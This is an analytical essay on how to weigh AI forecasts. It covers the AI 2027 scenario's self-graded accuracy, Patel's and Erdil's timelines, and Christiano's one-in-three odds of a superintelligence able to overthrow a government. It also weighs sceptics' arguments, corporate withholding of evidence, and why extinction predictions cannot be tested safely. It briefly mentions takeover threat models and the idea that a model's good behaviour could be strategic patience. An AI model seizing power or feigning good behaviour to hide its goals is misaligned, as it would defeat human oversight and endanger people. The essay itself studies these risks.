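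The "AI 2027" scenario has come closer than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised this to about 75%. This is a self-assessment, and the 70% to 90% range that Todd cites is not an independent check because it also comes from the AI Futures Project. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

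This record is a good reason to give more weight to further capability forecasts from people who expected fast progress, but a much weaker reason to accept their forecasts of catastrophe. Todd's comparison doesn't test whether an AI could overpower people or would want to, and the scenario's deadly ending is set in 2030.

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

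His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research suits such systems even better. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a training method works, so a machine that can try thousands of combinations of known ideas is very useful. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

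A weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that checking a proof takes almost no resources, whereas checking a training method takes chips and time, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure applies to training methods but hardly at all to proofs. The figure for Claude also measures who directs the work, not how much better the results are. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity in ordinary jobs.

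Erdil has seen the same results in mathematics but expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and that robots will do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 at slightly above 50%. By the end of that year, it should be fairly clear whose forecast of the speed of AI progress was closer.

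One year will provide less evidence about more extreme forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 2%. A year without such a superintelligence would then be 67% likely on Christiano's view and 98% likely on the sceptic's, which is only about one and a half times as likely.

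### What responsible scepticism can still claim

The philosopher Dan Williams defines responsible scepticism as accepting that AI has improved rapidly and that machines could in principle reproduce human abilities. Sceptics who meet this definition do not dismiss today's models as "fancy auto-complete" or confidently predict that progress is about to stop.

A responsible sceptic can still doubt three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly accelerate it, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams's first reason for doubt is a low starting probability, like Thorstad's. Bayes' rule allows a sceptic to start there, but not to answer each new piece of evidence by citing the same low probability again. A sceptic who began 2026 with a low estimate should have ended the year with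 a higher one.

Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the other side might be right, and that governments should give this possibility a lot of weight. He concedes that the best sceptical arguments do not challenge AI's direction, but this weakens the case against existential risk less than it may appear to, because none of the three claims is about what a superintelligence would want. Someone could accept all three and still deny that its goals would conflict with human survival, though the dispute would then be about training and oversight, where the evidence is mixed.

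### Why the best evidence may be missing

Companies hold most of the evidence about speed. METR says that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. If the rule is to withhold whatever could help other developers move faster, a company will hide a successful method more carefully than a failed one, and outsiders will tend to see the least evidence when progress is accelerating most. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing only the times between doublings, which would reveal little about how anyone achieved them.

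People on both sides can also change their standards after seeing a result. Todd recalls that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". After the breakthroughs, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was still very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Ord's distinction is sound, but a critic who had said AI would not solve famous problems can't adopt it without first admitting the mistake. Newport's phrase "simply scaling" makes a similar shift possible, since new systems nearly always include some change besides size. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so even enormous effects from AI would not refute it unless they came much faster than the effects of those technologies.

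Defenders of the risk argument can also avoid refutation. They can explain a model's good behaviour as patience, and Christiano's forecast applies only if nobody slows down, but Anthropic has already slowed down to some extent. The best protection is for both sides to write down in advance which result would settle the question, by what date, and who will judge it. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for making enough dated predictions that readers can see where they were wrong.

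The central claim cannot be tested safely. Bensinger and colleagues predict that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Human survival until someone builds one is equally likely on both views, so it is not evidence for either. If the prediction is true, nobody will be left to record that the critics were wrong. The best evidence against it would be many years of living safely alongside a superintelligence, which people could get only by taking the risk first.
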